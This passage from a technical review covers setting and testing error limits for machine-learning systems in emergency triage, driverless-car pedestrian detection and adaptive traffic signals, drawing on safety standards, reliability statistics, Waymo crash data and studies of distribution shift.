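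A limit of 5% is far stricter than measured human performance. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments from 2016 to 2020. Nurses using the index, which is the triage scale in most US emergency departments, put 65.9% of the patients with high-acuity needs in level 1 or 2, with a specificity of 83.4%. At those rates, nurses in the hospital above would miss nearly seven high-acuity patients a day and rate 30 others as too urgent.

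Sax and colleagues classed 3.3% of all visits as undertriaged and 28.9% as overtriaged. The 3.3% looks much better than missing 34% of high-acuity patients, mainly because its denominator is all visits, most of which involve no critical illness. Both good and poor systems could therefore meet a requirement of "undertriage below 5%" if it doesn't name the denominator.

The error rate also depends on how a serious case is defined. The researchers counted patients as high-acuity if they needed a critical treatment during the visit. This measure cannot fully account for patients who got worse unexpectedly after triage. Patients received concentrated glucose for low blood sugar in 11,984 of the 57,794 visits that the researchers considered meaningful undertriage. A hospital that left this treatment out of its definition could report a noticeably lower error rate without changing its care. The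 study also covers only version 4 of the index, and a newer version has since come out.

Nurses miss a third of these patients, so matching their performance would be a weak target for a new model. Sax and colleagues do not propose an acceptable level for either error, and say that hospitals first need to know more about how each affects patients. Trauma services, which decide whether an injured person goes to a specialist centre, set separate targets for the two errors and accept much more overtriage than undertriage. Emergency departments can follow the same principle, but they need their own figures because their patients and the consequences of a wrong rating differ.

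### Absolute rules and waiting times at junctions

Traffic signals must never show conflicting greens, and the junction controller enforces this rule outside the model. Training alone would be a poor way to enforce it. *Machine learning with requirements* describes six models that label road events in video, and 243 logical rules for their labels, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At every confidence threshold the researchers chose, at least 89% of predictions broke at least one rule. This shows that good accuracy scores are not evidence that a model obeys a rule. It does not show that models cannot learn the rules, because nobody had built the rules into these six.

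Delay and pedestrian waiting time call for statistical limits on the model, which a city can also derive from tolerable harm. Suppose 20% of the people who wait more than 90 seconds cross on red, 1 in 100,000 of those crossings causes an injury, and the city tolerates one such injury a year. It can then accept 500,000 long waits a year, or about 1.4% of all crossings if there are 100,000 pedestrian crossings a day.

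A limit on the average wait would not protect the pedestrians who wait longest. If 95% of pedestrians wait 30 seconds and 5% wait 200 seconds, the average is 38.5 seconds, which meets a limit of 40. The city could also fit a timer that forces a green light for pedestrians after 120 seconds. This would cap every wait at 120 seconds, and the requirement on the model could then also limit how often the timer is triggered.

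### What the engineering standards contribute

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It groups safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, and a higher level calls for more demanding development methods:

| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure probability per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
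| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The column for failures per demand applies only to functions that the system needs at most once a year, so the failures per hour determine the level of a camera model that encounters a pedestrian every hour. If the model misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, it fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is ten times too often even for level 1. The column for failures per demand would have put it on the border between levels 3 and 4. The camera and lidar together fail 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is on the border between levels 2 and 3.

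ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles and covers harm from hardware and software faults. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, then look up a level from A to D in a table. Werling and colleagues point out that the standard assumes the specification is safe. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for potholes, driving fast over one is not a fault. The standard also calls for developers to fix every error they find, which is unrealistic for a pedestrian detector because it will always miss some pedestrians.

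ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a detector works as designed but low sun hides a cyclist. An annex gives a formula much like the one in the pedestrian example. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise it for treating hazardous behaviours one at a time, although several can lead to the same harm and their risks must be added. The formula also treats the other factors as known from field data, although they can depend on the system. A car that works only behind another vehicle, for instance, will follow trucks more often and so be exposed more often to ice falling from their roofs. The standard's binding clauses do not require numbers, so a manufacturer can assess these risks qualitatively.

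ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses learned components in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive their requirements from the safety requirements assigned to the AI system, a definition of its inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. The specification also covers monitoring in use and the quality and coverage of training and test data, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) states that ordinary code that prepares the inputs stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

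Werling and colleagues identify a gap between these documents. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from an error rate already assigned to the AI component under the older standards, but ISO 21448 is vague about how to derive limits for a vehicle's parts from a limit for the whole vehicle. Manufacturers therefore have to derive and justify the limits for the parts themselves. The three ISO documents cover only road vehicles, so developers of triage tools and traffic signals can use the reasoning but can't claim conformity.

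### Why hardware failure rates do not transfer

Relays wear out, and those of the same type usually fail at different times. Engineers can count failures among thousands of them and expect a similar rate next year under similar conditions. Learned software does not wear out, but every car with the same model makes the same mistake when given the same image. The failure rate therefore depends on the city as well as the model, because the city affects how often cars encounter such images.

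Werling and colleagues say that ordinary software also lacks a broadly accepted method for validating reliability statistically, so the standards prescribe development methods instead, such as automatic code analysis and tests that run every line. Experience with past projects supports these methods. They find coding errors, but a neural network with flawless code can still miss a pedestrian because of what it learned from its data.

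Rules for redundant hardware also suit machine learning models poorly. ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A camera model that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 does not meet that requirement, even if the camera and lidar together are good enough.

In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues propose measuring the reliability of a whole function, such as pedestrian detection, instead of a single sensor. They would report it separately for pedestrians 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres away, because a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h. They also give missed pedestrians more weight than false detections. The resulting measure reflects harm more closely than a single accuracy score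 does, but it still depends on the validation data.

### Writing the requirement

To make a limit checkable, its authors have to include the assumptions behind it. The figures in this table continue the three examples and are illustrative:

| | Driverless cars | Triage | Traffic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The camera model misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians to whom the car must react | At most 5% of high-acuity patients get level 3, 4 or 5; specificity is at least 80% | At most 1.4% of pedestrians wait more than 90 seconds |
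| Data conditions | One encounter an hour, city streets, no fog | 200 adult arrivals a day, 20 of them high-acuity | 100,000 pedestrian crossings a day, all cameras working |
| Subgroups | Separate limits for children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing at night | At most 8% missed in any listed age, ethnic or medical group | At most 3% long waits at any single crossing |
| Other safeguards | The lidar misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the camera's misses | A nurse reviews every rating | A timer forces a green after 120 seconds |
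| Valid until | 12 months pass, or the sensors or service area change | Six months pass, or high-acuity arrivals exceed 20 a day for a month | 12 months pass, or the street layout changes |

Without the subgroup row, a model could meet the overall limit of 5% while missing 20% of high-acuity patients in a group that makes up a tenth of all high-acuity patients, and 3.3% of the rest. The differences in undertriage that Sax and colleagues found are a reason to choose particular groups. The risk was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 30% higher for people taking insulin or sulfonylureas (both diabetes drugs) than for people taking neither.

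In the driving example from Kuwajima and colleagues, the target for fine days is to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. Pedestrians get priority because they are common on those days. Prioritising road users by how common they are may work well on average, but it gives less protection to a pedestrian out on a night when pedestrians are rare. Setting a minimum recognition rate for every condition avoids this.

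The National Academies also recommend specifying how much training data is needed and what kinds of variation it must include. Developers can train on increasing amounts of data, plot accuracy against the amount, and estimate how much more they need to reach the target. If the additional data would cost too much, they can accept a weaker model and strengthen another safeguard, but they then have to repeat the derivation with the new figures.

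The requirement should also expire early if the figures used to derive it change. If pedestrian encounters rise from one an hour to two, the camera must miss no more than 1 person in 20,000, and a model that just met the old limit now uses twice its share of the budget. The same happens if a new lidar fails to detect 1 in 500 of the people the camera misses, instead of 1 in 1,000. The operator therefore needs to track the encounter rate and the lidar's performance as well as the camera model's errors.

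## Testing before release, and how much it can prove

A limit such as 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 is useful only if someone can check whether a system meets it. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the National Academies point out that such methods do not scale to large neural networks, so developers have to rely on testing. How much testing they need depends mainly on how rare failures must be.

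### Driving without a death

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

A fleet whose death rate is exactly the limit p should rarely pass the test. If testers accept a 5% chance that such a fleet passes, they set e^(−pT) = 0.05, which gives T = ln 20 ÷ p, or about 3 ÷ p. A fleet that drives this long without a death has shown with 95% confidence that its death rate is below p.

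For the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, T is 30 million hours. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million km. A thousand cars running 20 hours a day would need just over four years to cover that distance, far longer than one version of the driving software stays in use.

The test also fails many fleets that are safer than required. A fleet with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. Testers can allow for one death, but the fleet must then drive 47 million hours.

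Testing the camera and lidar separately helps less than one might expect. Showing that a camera model misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, which a thousand cars can collect in 30 hours if each has one encounter an hour. But this limit is sufficient only if the lidar misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera misses. Checking that takes about 3,000 camera misses, or 30 million hours of driving with a camera that just meets its limit. Engineers can stage scenes that are difficult for cameras, but they have to show that the staged misses resemble real ones.

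### Triage and traffic signals

Triage models are much easier to test. If a model misses exactly 5% of high-acuity patients, its chance of rating 59 of them without a miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A test with 59 high-acuity patients and no misses therefore shows a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A test that allows up to two misses needs 124 high-acuity patients to show the same. Good models are more likely to pass the larger test. A model that misses 1% of high-acuity patients has a 55% chance of passing the test with 59 patients and an 87% chance of passing the one with 124.

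A hospital with 20 high-acuity patients a day sees 59 in three days and 124 in just over six. The model can run silently while nurses triage as usual, and the hospital usually knows within a day or so who was seriously ill. Old records are quicker to use because they already contain the outcomes. A three-day sample from July is weak evidence of how the model will perform in January, so testers should spread the sample over the year.

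Testing takes longer for subgroups. Showing that a model misses less than 8% of the high-acuity patients in a particular group requires testing it on 36 of them without a miss. If the group makes up 5% of high-acuity patients and the hospital sees one such patient from the group a day, the test takes more than a month.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain why systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. They consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours and assume each test takes 0.1 seconds. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month would need 16 days. They caution that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. A triage model gets an input every few minutes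 and has a far less demanding limit on failure probability, and testers can check its answers against old records.

A city can quickly test waiting times at traffic signals, but not injury rates. With 100,000 pedestrian crossings a day, it can estimate the share of long waits within a few weeks. The limit on long waits is based on tolerating one injury a year, and showing directly that the injury rate is below that would take three years without an injury.

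### Three arguments that testing is not enough

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that even if 10,000 copies of their aircraft software system ran in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They then examined reliability growth models, which use the failures found during debugging to predict how reliable a program will become. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their reliability target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

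Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a failure-free test should lead an observer to expect. For someone with no prior belief about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires either observing a billion such hours or starting with strong evidence from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that confidence in the fix requires another long run. This is a particular problem for neural networks because retraining can change their outputs for many inputs at once.

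American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe, and about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release.

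Driving the 8.8 billion miles would take 100 cars about 400 years. A post on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), calls this calculation "silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need 14 years. The objection is fair for a fleet already on the road, but a developer cannot put 100,000 cars on public roads to find out whether they are safe enough to release.

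RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma, in which early release might help the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, but crashes by immature cars could cause a backlash that stops the industry. In a later review of their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict requirement for the first years of use. They see this as a political decision about acceptable risk, and as more honest than overstating the technical evidence.

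### Milder events, simulation and prior evidence

One option is to count events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries. The United States had about 70 reported road injuries for every death in 2013, so a fleet collects evidence about injuries much faster. But estimating a death rate from an injury rate requires a stable ratio between the two, and driverless cars may have a different ratio from human drivers. If a car avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at full speed, its injury rate would make it look less deadly than it is.

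Developers can drive billions of kilometres in simulation at low cost. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but argue that the doubt then moves to the test software and the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. If the simulator doesn't reproduce glare from a wet road, no number of simulated kilometres will reveal that glare hides cyclists. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, say that using simulation requires evidence that it is realistic, high coverage of scenarios, and some real-world testing.

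*Conservative Bayesian inference* adds evidence from before the test. The assessor only has to state a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the death rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. Here, that distribution puts 90% on a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ and 10% on a rate just above the limit of 10⁻⁷. After T hours without a death, the confidence that the fleet meets the limit is at least

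0.9e^(−T/10⁸) ÷ (0.9e^(−T/10⁸) + 0.1e^(−T/10⁷))

Confidence reaches 95% after 8.3 million hours, which takes the thousand cars about 14 months instead of four years. If the initial confidence is 50%, reaching 95% takes 33 million hours by the same calculation, so the prior evidence saves no time.

An initial confidence of 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has met its goal in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the next project's expected chance of meeting the goal is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%, but someone would first have to show that each of those eight systems had a death rate of at most 10⁻⁸. Dong and colleagues also think the necessary prior knowledge is hard to gather for machine learning.

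### Weighting the test by expected use

Testers can also use their effort better by choosing which conditions to test. In a city where 10% of pedestrian encounters happen on rainy nights, a random sample of 1,000 encounters contains about 100 from such nights. If the detector misses 10% of those, the standard error of that estimate is 3 percentage points. Testing 400 rainy-night encounters halves the standard error. The testers then weight the miss rate for each condition by the operational profile, so the extra rainy nights do not distort the overall result.

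Dong and colleagues apply this idea to very small regions of the input space. Their reliability assessment model estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls into region i, called a cell, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The demonstration uses points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes.

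1. They measure the smallest distance between two points of different classes, 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller, with sides of 0.004. This gives 62,500 cells, and each should contain only one class.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall into each cell. To do this, they replace every recorded point with a small, smooth hill and add up the hills.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If the cell contains recorded points, their label is the correct answer. If it is empty, the answer that the classifier itself gives most often counts as correct. If the recorded points have different labels, the whole cell counts as wrong.
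4. They multiply the error rate of each cell by its probability, add up the results and calculate an upper confidence bound from the variances.

The weighted estimate of the error rate is 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on an ordinary test set. The unweighted average over all cells is lower, at 0.30%, because the classifier makes most of its errors near the border between the classes, where inputs are also common.

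The paper's upper bound of 0.4899% doesn't match its results table. The table gives a variance of 0.000004, which yields a bound of about 0.88% under the paper's own formula. Either the bound is too low or the values listed as variances are actually standard deviations.

Photographs have far too many possible cells to check each one, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a short list of numbers, use the list to estimate how common the image is, and test small variations of a random selection of images. They tried this on standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle and a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs.

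The method rests on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Different classes are a minimum distance apart, and the data show how far | New data contain two classes closer together |
| The data represent actual use | Developers collected equal numbers of each class |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | The cells are too large |
| The model does better than guessing in every cell | It consistently misreads an unusual object |
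| Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Some kinds of lighting are more common than others |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One gap in the data affects many cells |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only some of them | The estimate of how common each image is may be poor |

The fourth assumption is the most worrying for safety. If a classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the vote counts that answer as correct and the method records no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest asking people to label such cells. Where the other assumptions hold, testers facing covariate shift can keep each cell's error rate and need only update the probabilities.

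The result is also an error rate per image. To convert that into missed pedestrians or deaths per hour, a manufacturer has to work out how errors in successive images are related and how the rest of the car responds to them.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo publishes the largest body of evidence on driverless cars discussed here, on a page called *Waymo Safety Impact*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate:

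| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

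Waymo plots its own confidence intervals in charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

The benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, but makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. In an earlier edition of the page, Waymo says the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The cities get no significant snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in it.

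Waymo's own staff carry out the comparison. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company lists the crash reports it used so that others can repeat the calculation. Still, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Some serious injuries may be missing, because Waymo confirms them through police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Only three such crashes are confirmed, so three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

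The UN rules set a higher standard than the average driver, but Waymo would still do well against a much stricter benchmark than that average. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, they would have had 29 over this distance. Waymo had three, which is 90% fewer.

The mileage is enough to settle the question for injuries and, more roughly, for serious injuries across these cities combined, but not for every city or crash type. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which appears as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, but that difference is not statistically significant either.

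Deaths are too rare for a firm answer. At the US average, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would show only that the rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US average. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which makes the statistics stronger but doesn't show whether deaths alone have fallen by as much. The ratio of mild to severe crashes may not be fixed. In the table, about 6% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers involve a serious injury or death, compared with 2% of Waymo's.

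The miles also span several years of software changes. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single software version. Showing that one version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers would take about 14 million miles without such a crash, which the fleet would drive in less than a month.

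### A triage model in three hospitals

Field evidence for triage is more modest. According to iatroX, nurses' sensitivity rose from 78.8% to 83.1% with Levin and colleagues' tool, which is still far from meeting a 5% limit on missed patients. At 83.1%, they would miss about ten of 59 critical-care patients, where the test allows none. Unlike a silent test, though, this before-and-after comparison shows what nurses do with the tool.

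A difference of 4.3 percentage points is also hard to separate from chance in a small hospital. A study would need about 640 critical-care patients before the change and 640 after it for such a difference to reach statistical significance. If three hospitals each see 50 of these patients a month, each period lasts more than four months. The first period could then fall in summer and the second in winter, when illnesses and crowding are different. Hospitals could avoid this by switching the tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Ideally, researchers with no ties to the tool's maker would run the study.

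### When future use differs from the test

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the test. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Weighting by expected use solves this problem only for conditions that the testers included and where the correct answers have not changed. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system, trained on data from patients at a university hospital, that makes more errors at a veterans' hospital because cases that were rare in its training data are common there.

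A longer test does not help if it leaves out the conditions that matter. Suppose a fleet causes 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour on dry roads and 10⁻⁶ in snow. In a city without snow, it has a 74% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death, and it should pass because its death rate there is below the limit. If it then moves to a city where it snows during 20% of driving hours, its death rate rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the limit, even though its software has not changed.

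## How traffic data change and what that does to signal control

Traffic at a junction changes both within a day and over years, and conventional signals adapt poorly to these changes. Engineers often set them from periodic traffic counts and often revise them only every three to five years, according to Miovision (2026), a company that sells retiming software. A learned controller reacts to live data, so it can give a longer green to a longer queue, but it may make poor decisions in traffic unlike its training data.

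| Source of change | Effect on the data | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Lanes into town fill in the morning, lanes out of town in the evening | Hours, recurring |
| Season | Holidays remove school trips; in snow, fewer cars get through each green | Months, recurring |
| New roads and housing | Some turning movements grow and others shrink | Months or years, lasting |
| Roadworks | The same number of cars causes a longer queue | Overnight, often for weeks |
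| Travel habits | Working from home thins out some rush hours | Gradual |
| Failing detectors | Recorded counts no longer match the traffic | Sudden or gradual, until repair |
| Rerouting | Drivers move to roads where the new timings save time | Days or months |

Rerouting differs from the other changes because the controller causes it. Suppose new signal timings save a minute on a main road. Drivers on a parallel street notice and switch, the main road fills up, and part of the saving disappears. The controller now has to handle traffic that did not exist when its developers collected their data. A simulation that fixes every vehicle's route in advance omits this effect.

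### Failing detectors

*ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025) reports that 98% of state road districts and 94% of local agencies with signalised junctions use detection technology. One common type is the inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road that senses the metal in a vehicle above it. The Oregon Department of Transportation found performance issues with more than half of the loops in one study, and recommended continual monitoring of all types of detector. The study covered selected sites, and a loop with performance issues may still detect some cars, so the result is not a statewide failure rate.

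A Federal Highway Administration handbook describes how detector faults affect conventional signal control. If a loop is stuck signalling a waiting vehicle, the green runs to its maximum length even when the road is empty. If the loop stops detecting vehicles, technicians usually set the controller to give that approach its maximum green in every cycle, which can increase delay at the junction by 50% or more. A learned controller needs a similar rule, because a dead detector and an empty lane can produce the same reading.

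In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one traffic simulator and moved them to another that stood in for the real street. On ten road networks, they disabled each lane's detector with a probability of 5% to 70%. This typically lengthened journeys less than restricting detectors to a short stretch before the stop line. Performance fell most when the lights changed 20 to 60 seconds after the controller's decision. The losses were generally largest on congested networks.

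Al Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 ways of reducing such losses. Methods that estimated the missing information, such as the true vehicle count behind a noisy reading, tended to work better than methods that made the controller less sensitive to errors. But when detectors failed, even the best method could make journeys longer than no correction would, so a city should test a correction on its own network before relying on it.

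### A controller trained on one hour of traffic

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a controller on one hour of traffic and tested it on other hours. They used vehicle counts from the junction of State Street and Center Street in Orem, Utah, on 14 March 2023, and rebuilt the junction in a simulator. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and rewarded it for each vehicle that crossed. Its inputs were the colour of each light, the time since it last changed and the number of vehicles within 30 metres, the range of the radars at the real junction.

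The training data came from the hour between 7 and 8 a.m., with 3,978 vehicles. Tonguz and Taschin shuffled the departure times to create ten versions of that hour, then tested the controller on four hours from the same day:

| Hour | Distance from training hour | Throughput | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 a.m. | 0 | 0.98 | 74 seconds |
| 9–10 a.m. | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 seconds |
| 2–3 p.m. | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 seconds |
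| 5–6 p.m. | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 seconds |

Throughput is the share of the hour's scheduled vehicles that crossed the junction. Travel time starts at each vehicle's scheduled departure, so it includes any time spent waiting for space to enter the simulated road.

To calculate the distance, Tonguz and Taschin divide the traffic into eight phases, which are groups of movements such as left turns from one direction. They compare each phase's share of all vehicles and take the largest difference:

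D = max |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|

If a left turn accounts for 10% of vehicles in the training hour and 14% later, and no other share changes by more, D is 0.04.

Tonguz and Taschin call this the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance and describe it as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but their formula compares individual shares. If phases 1 to 4 each gain 2 percentage points and phases 5 to 8 each lose 2, the formula gives 0.02, while the cumulative gap after phase 4 is 0.08. If gains and losses alternate, both methods give 0.02. Since the numbering of the phases is arbitrary, the formula is arguably better suited to traffic than the standard KS distance. But a city that applied the cut-off with standard KS software could get quite different alarms.

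The later hours may differ from the training hour in both traffic volume and turning pattern, so Tonguz and Taschin also varied each separately. With the turning pattern fixed, throughput was highest near the training volume and fell when traffic was heavier or lighter. The fall in lighter traffic is better evidence of a training problem than the fall in heavier traffic, because fewer cars should make a junction easier to control.

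Tonguz and Taschin then ran 91 simulations that combined seven turning patterns with 13 traffic volumes. On average, an increase of 0.02 in the distance reduced throughput by 3.7% and lengthened travel time by 42%, although the travel time figure in the abstract is about 50%. An extra 500 vehicles reduced throughput by 4.3% and lengthened travel time by 76%. Two increases of 42% roughly double the travel time, so they suggest that a transport department could stop using the controller when the distance reaches 0.04.

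### Problems with the cut-off

In the paper's results, travel time had already tripled between 9 and 10 a.m., when the distance was only 0.032, so a city using the cut-off would have left the controller running. The distance measures shares of traffic, so it stays at zero if the traffic on every movement doubles. A usable rule would also need a limit on volume.

Tonguz and Taschin do not give the traffic volumes for the later hours, but their averages allow a rough estimate. If the effects of turning pattern and volume multiply, the new turning pattern at 5 p.m. would raise travel time from 74 to about 250 seconds, and about 830 extra vehicles would account for the rest of the increase to 635 seconds.

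The value of 0.04 is also uncertain because the main text labels the seven turning patterns from 0 to 0.6, while the appendix gives a range of 0 to 0.12. If the larger labels are correct and each step adds 42% to travel time, it would double at a distance of about 0.2.

In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) argue that average travel times are meaningful only while a controller can serve all the traffic, because otherwise the queues keep growing. In the Orem simulation, a third of the vehicles at 5 p.m. did not get across within the hour, so the 635 seconds probably depend on how long the simulation ran.

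The experiment simulates one junction and doesn't include a conventional controller under the same load. If well-tuned ordinary signals also took 500 seconds at 5 p.m., heavy traffic would explain most of the increase. The results show that a controller trained on traffic from one hour can perform badly in another, but they are too weak to support a general cut-off.

### Training on more varied traffic

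Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, compared reinforcement learning with actuated control, which uses fixed rules to lengthen or shorten green lights as detectors register vehicles. They simulated a hypothetical four-way junction and trained one controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three. They optimised the actuated control separately for each test pattern.

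One controller was trained on a single traffic pattern and the other on three, including that one. On the shared pattern, each reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement. On the most different pattern, the controller trained on one pattern caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while the controller trained on three still did better than actuated control on most movements. The broader training only slightly reduced performance on the shared pattern, but that controller needed about 1,250 simulated hours of training to stabilise, compared with fewer than 500 for the other.

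This is good evidence for varied training, since the actuated signals had an advantage they often lack on real streets, where timings may be years old. But two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays than under actuated control. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to the training goal of minimising total delay, which gives little weight to small groups of drivers.

A controller trained on one level of traffic can still work well at others. Song and colleagues trained three kinds of controller on a simulated road with three junctions, at a single traffic level close to the most that MaxPressure, a conventional method, could handle. All three kept queues stable over a much wider range of traffic than MaxPressure did. The simulated streets had one lane in each direction and no turning traffic, so the simulation could not include the change in turning patterns that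 caused trouble in Orem.

Developers also often report results only for ordinary conditions. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 34.4% less delay than actuated control and 46.3% less than fixed timings, in simulation under nominal conditions. A city would still need to know how much of that advantage remains after its traffic changes.

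### Forecasts from one year to the next

Signal systems that plan ahead also depend on traffic forecasts, and forecasting models can become much less accurate within a year. *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024) compares models on Californian road data from different years. On one set of sensors, a model's average error was 22.4 when it was trained and tested on 2019 data, but 49.7 when it was trained on 2018 data and tested on 2019 data. Another model's error rose only from 23.4 to 24.3. A city choosing between the two based on a same-year test would have picked the model whose error more than doubled. On a different set of sensors, the first model's error rose by only a third, from 16.8 to 22.4.

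Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (*Severe but Harmless*, 2026) tested whether statistical distances between old and new data can predict when traffic forecasts will get worse. They applied two pretrained forecasting models, without retraining, to nine shifts in the data, such as from weekdays to weekends or from one group of sensors to another. Forecasts stayed as accurate or improved in seven of the nine cases, and three distance measures, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS), failed to identify the harmful shifts. In San Diego, the shift to weekend traffic had the smallest distance of the three tested there, yet forecast errors rose by up to 29%.

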